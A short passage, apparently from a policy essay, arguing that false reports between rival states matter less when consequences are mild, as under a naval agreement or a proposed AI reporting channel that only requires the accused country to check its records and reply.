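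Rivals could instead limit the consequences of a report. In the experiment, one accusation eliminated a competitor, which gave the liar a large advantage. Under the naval agreement, a complaint led to a message from an attaché and an argument at the next annual meeting, so a false one gained little. A false report would also gain little in an AI channel that required the accused country only to search its records and reply. If the accused country also had to suspend its cyber tests, as in the port example, a rival could use false reports to slow that country's research.
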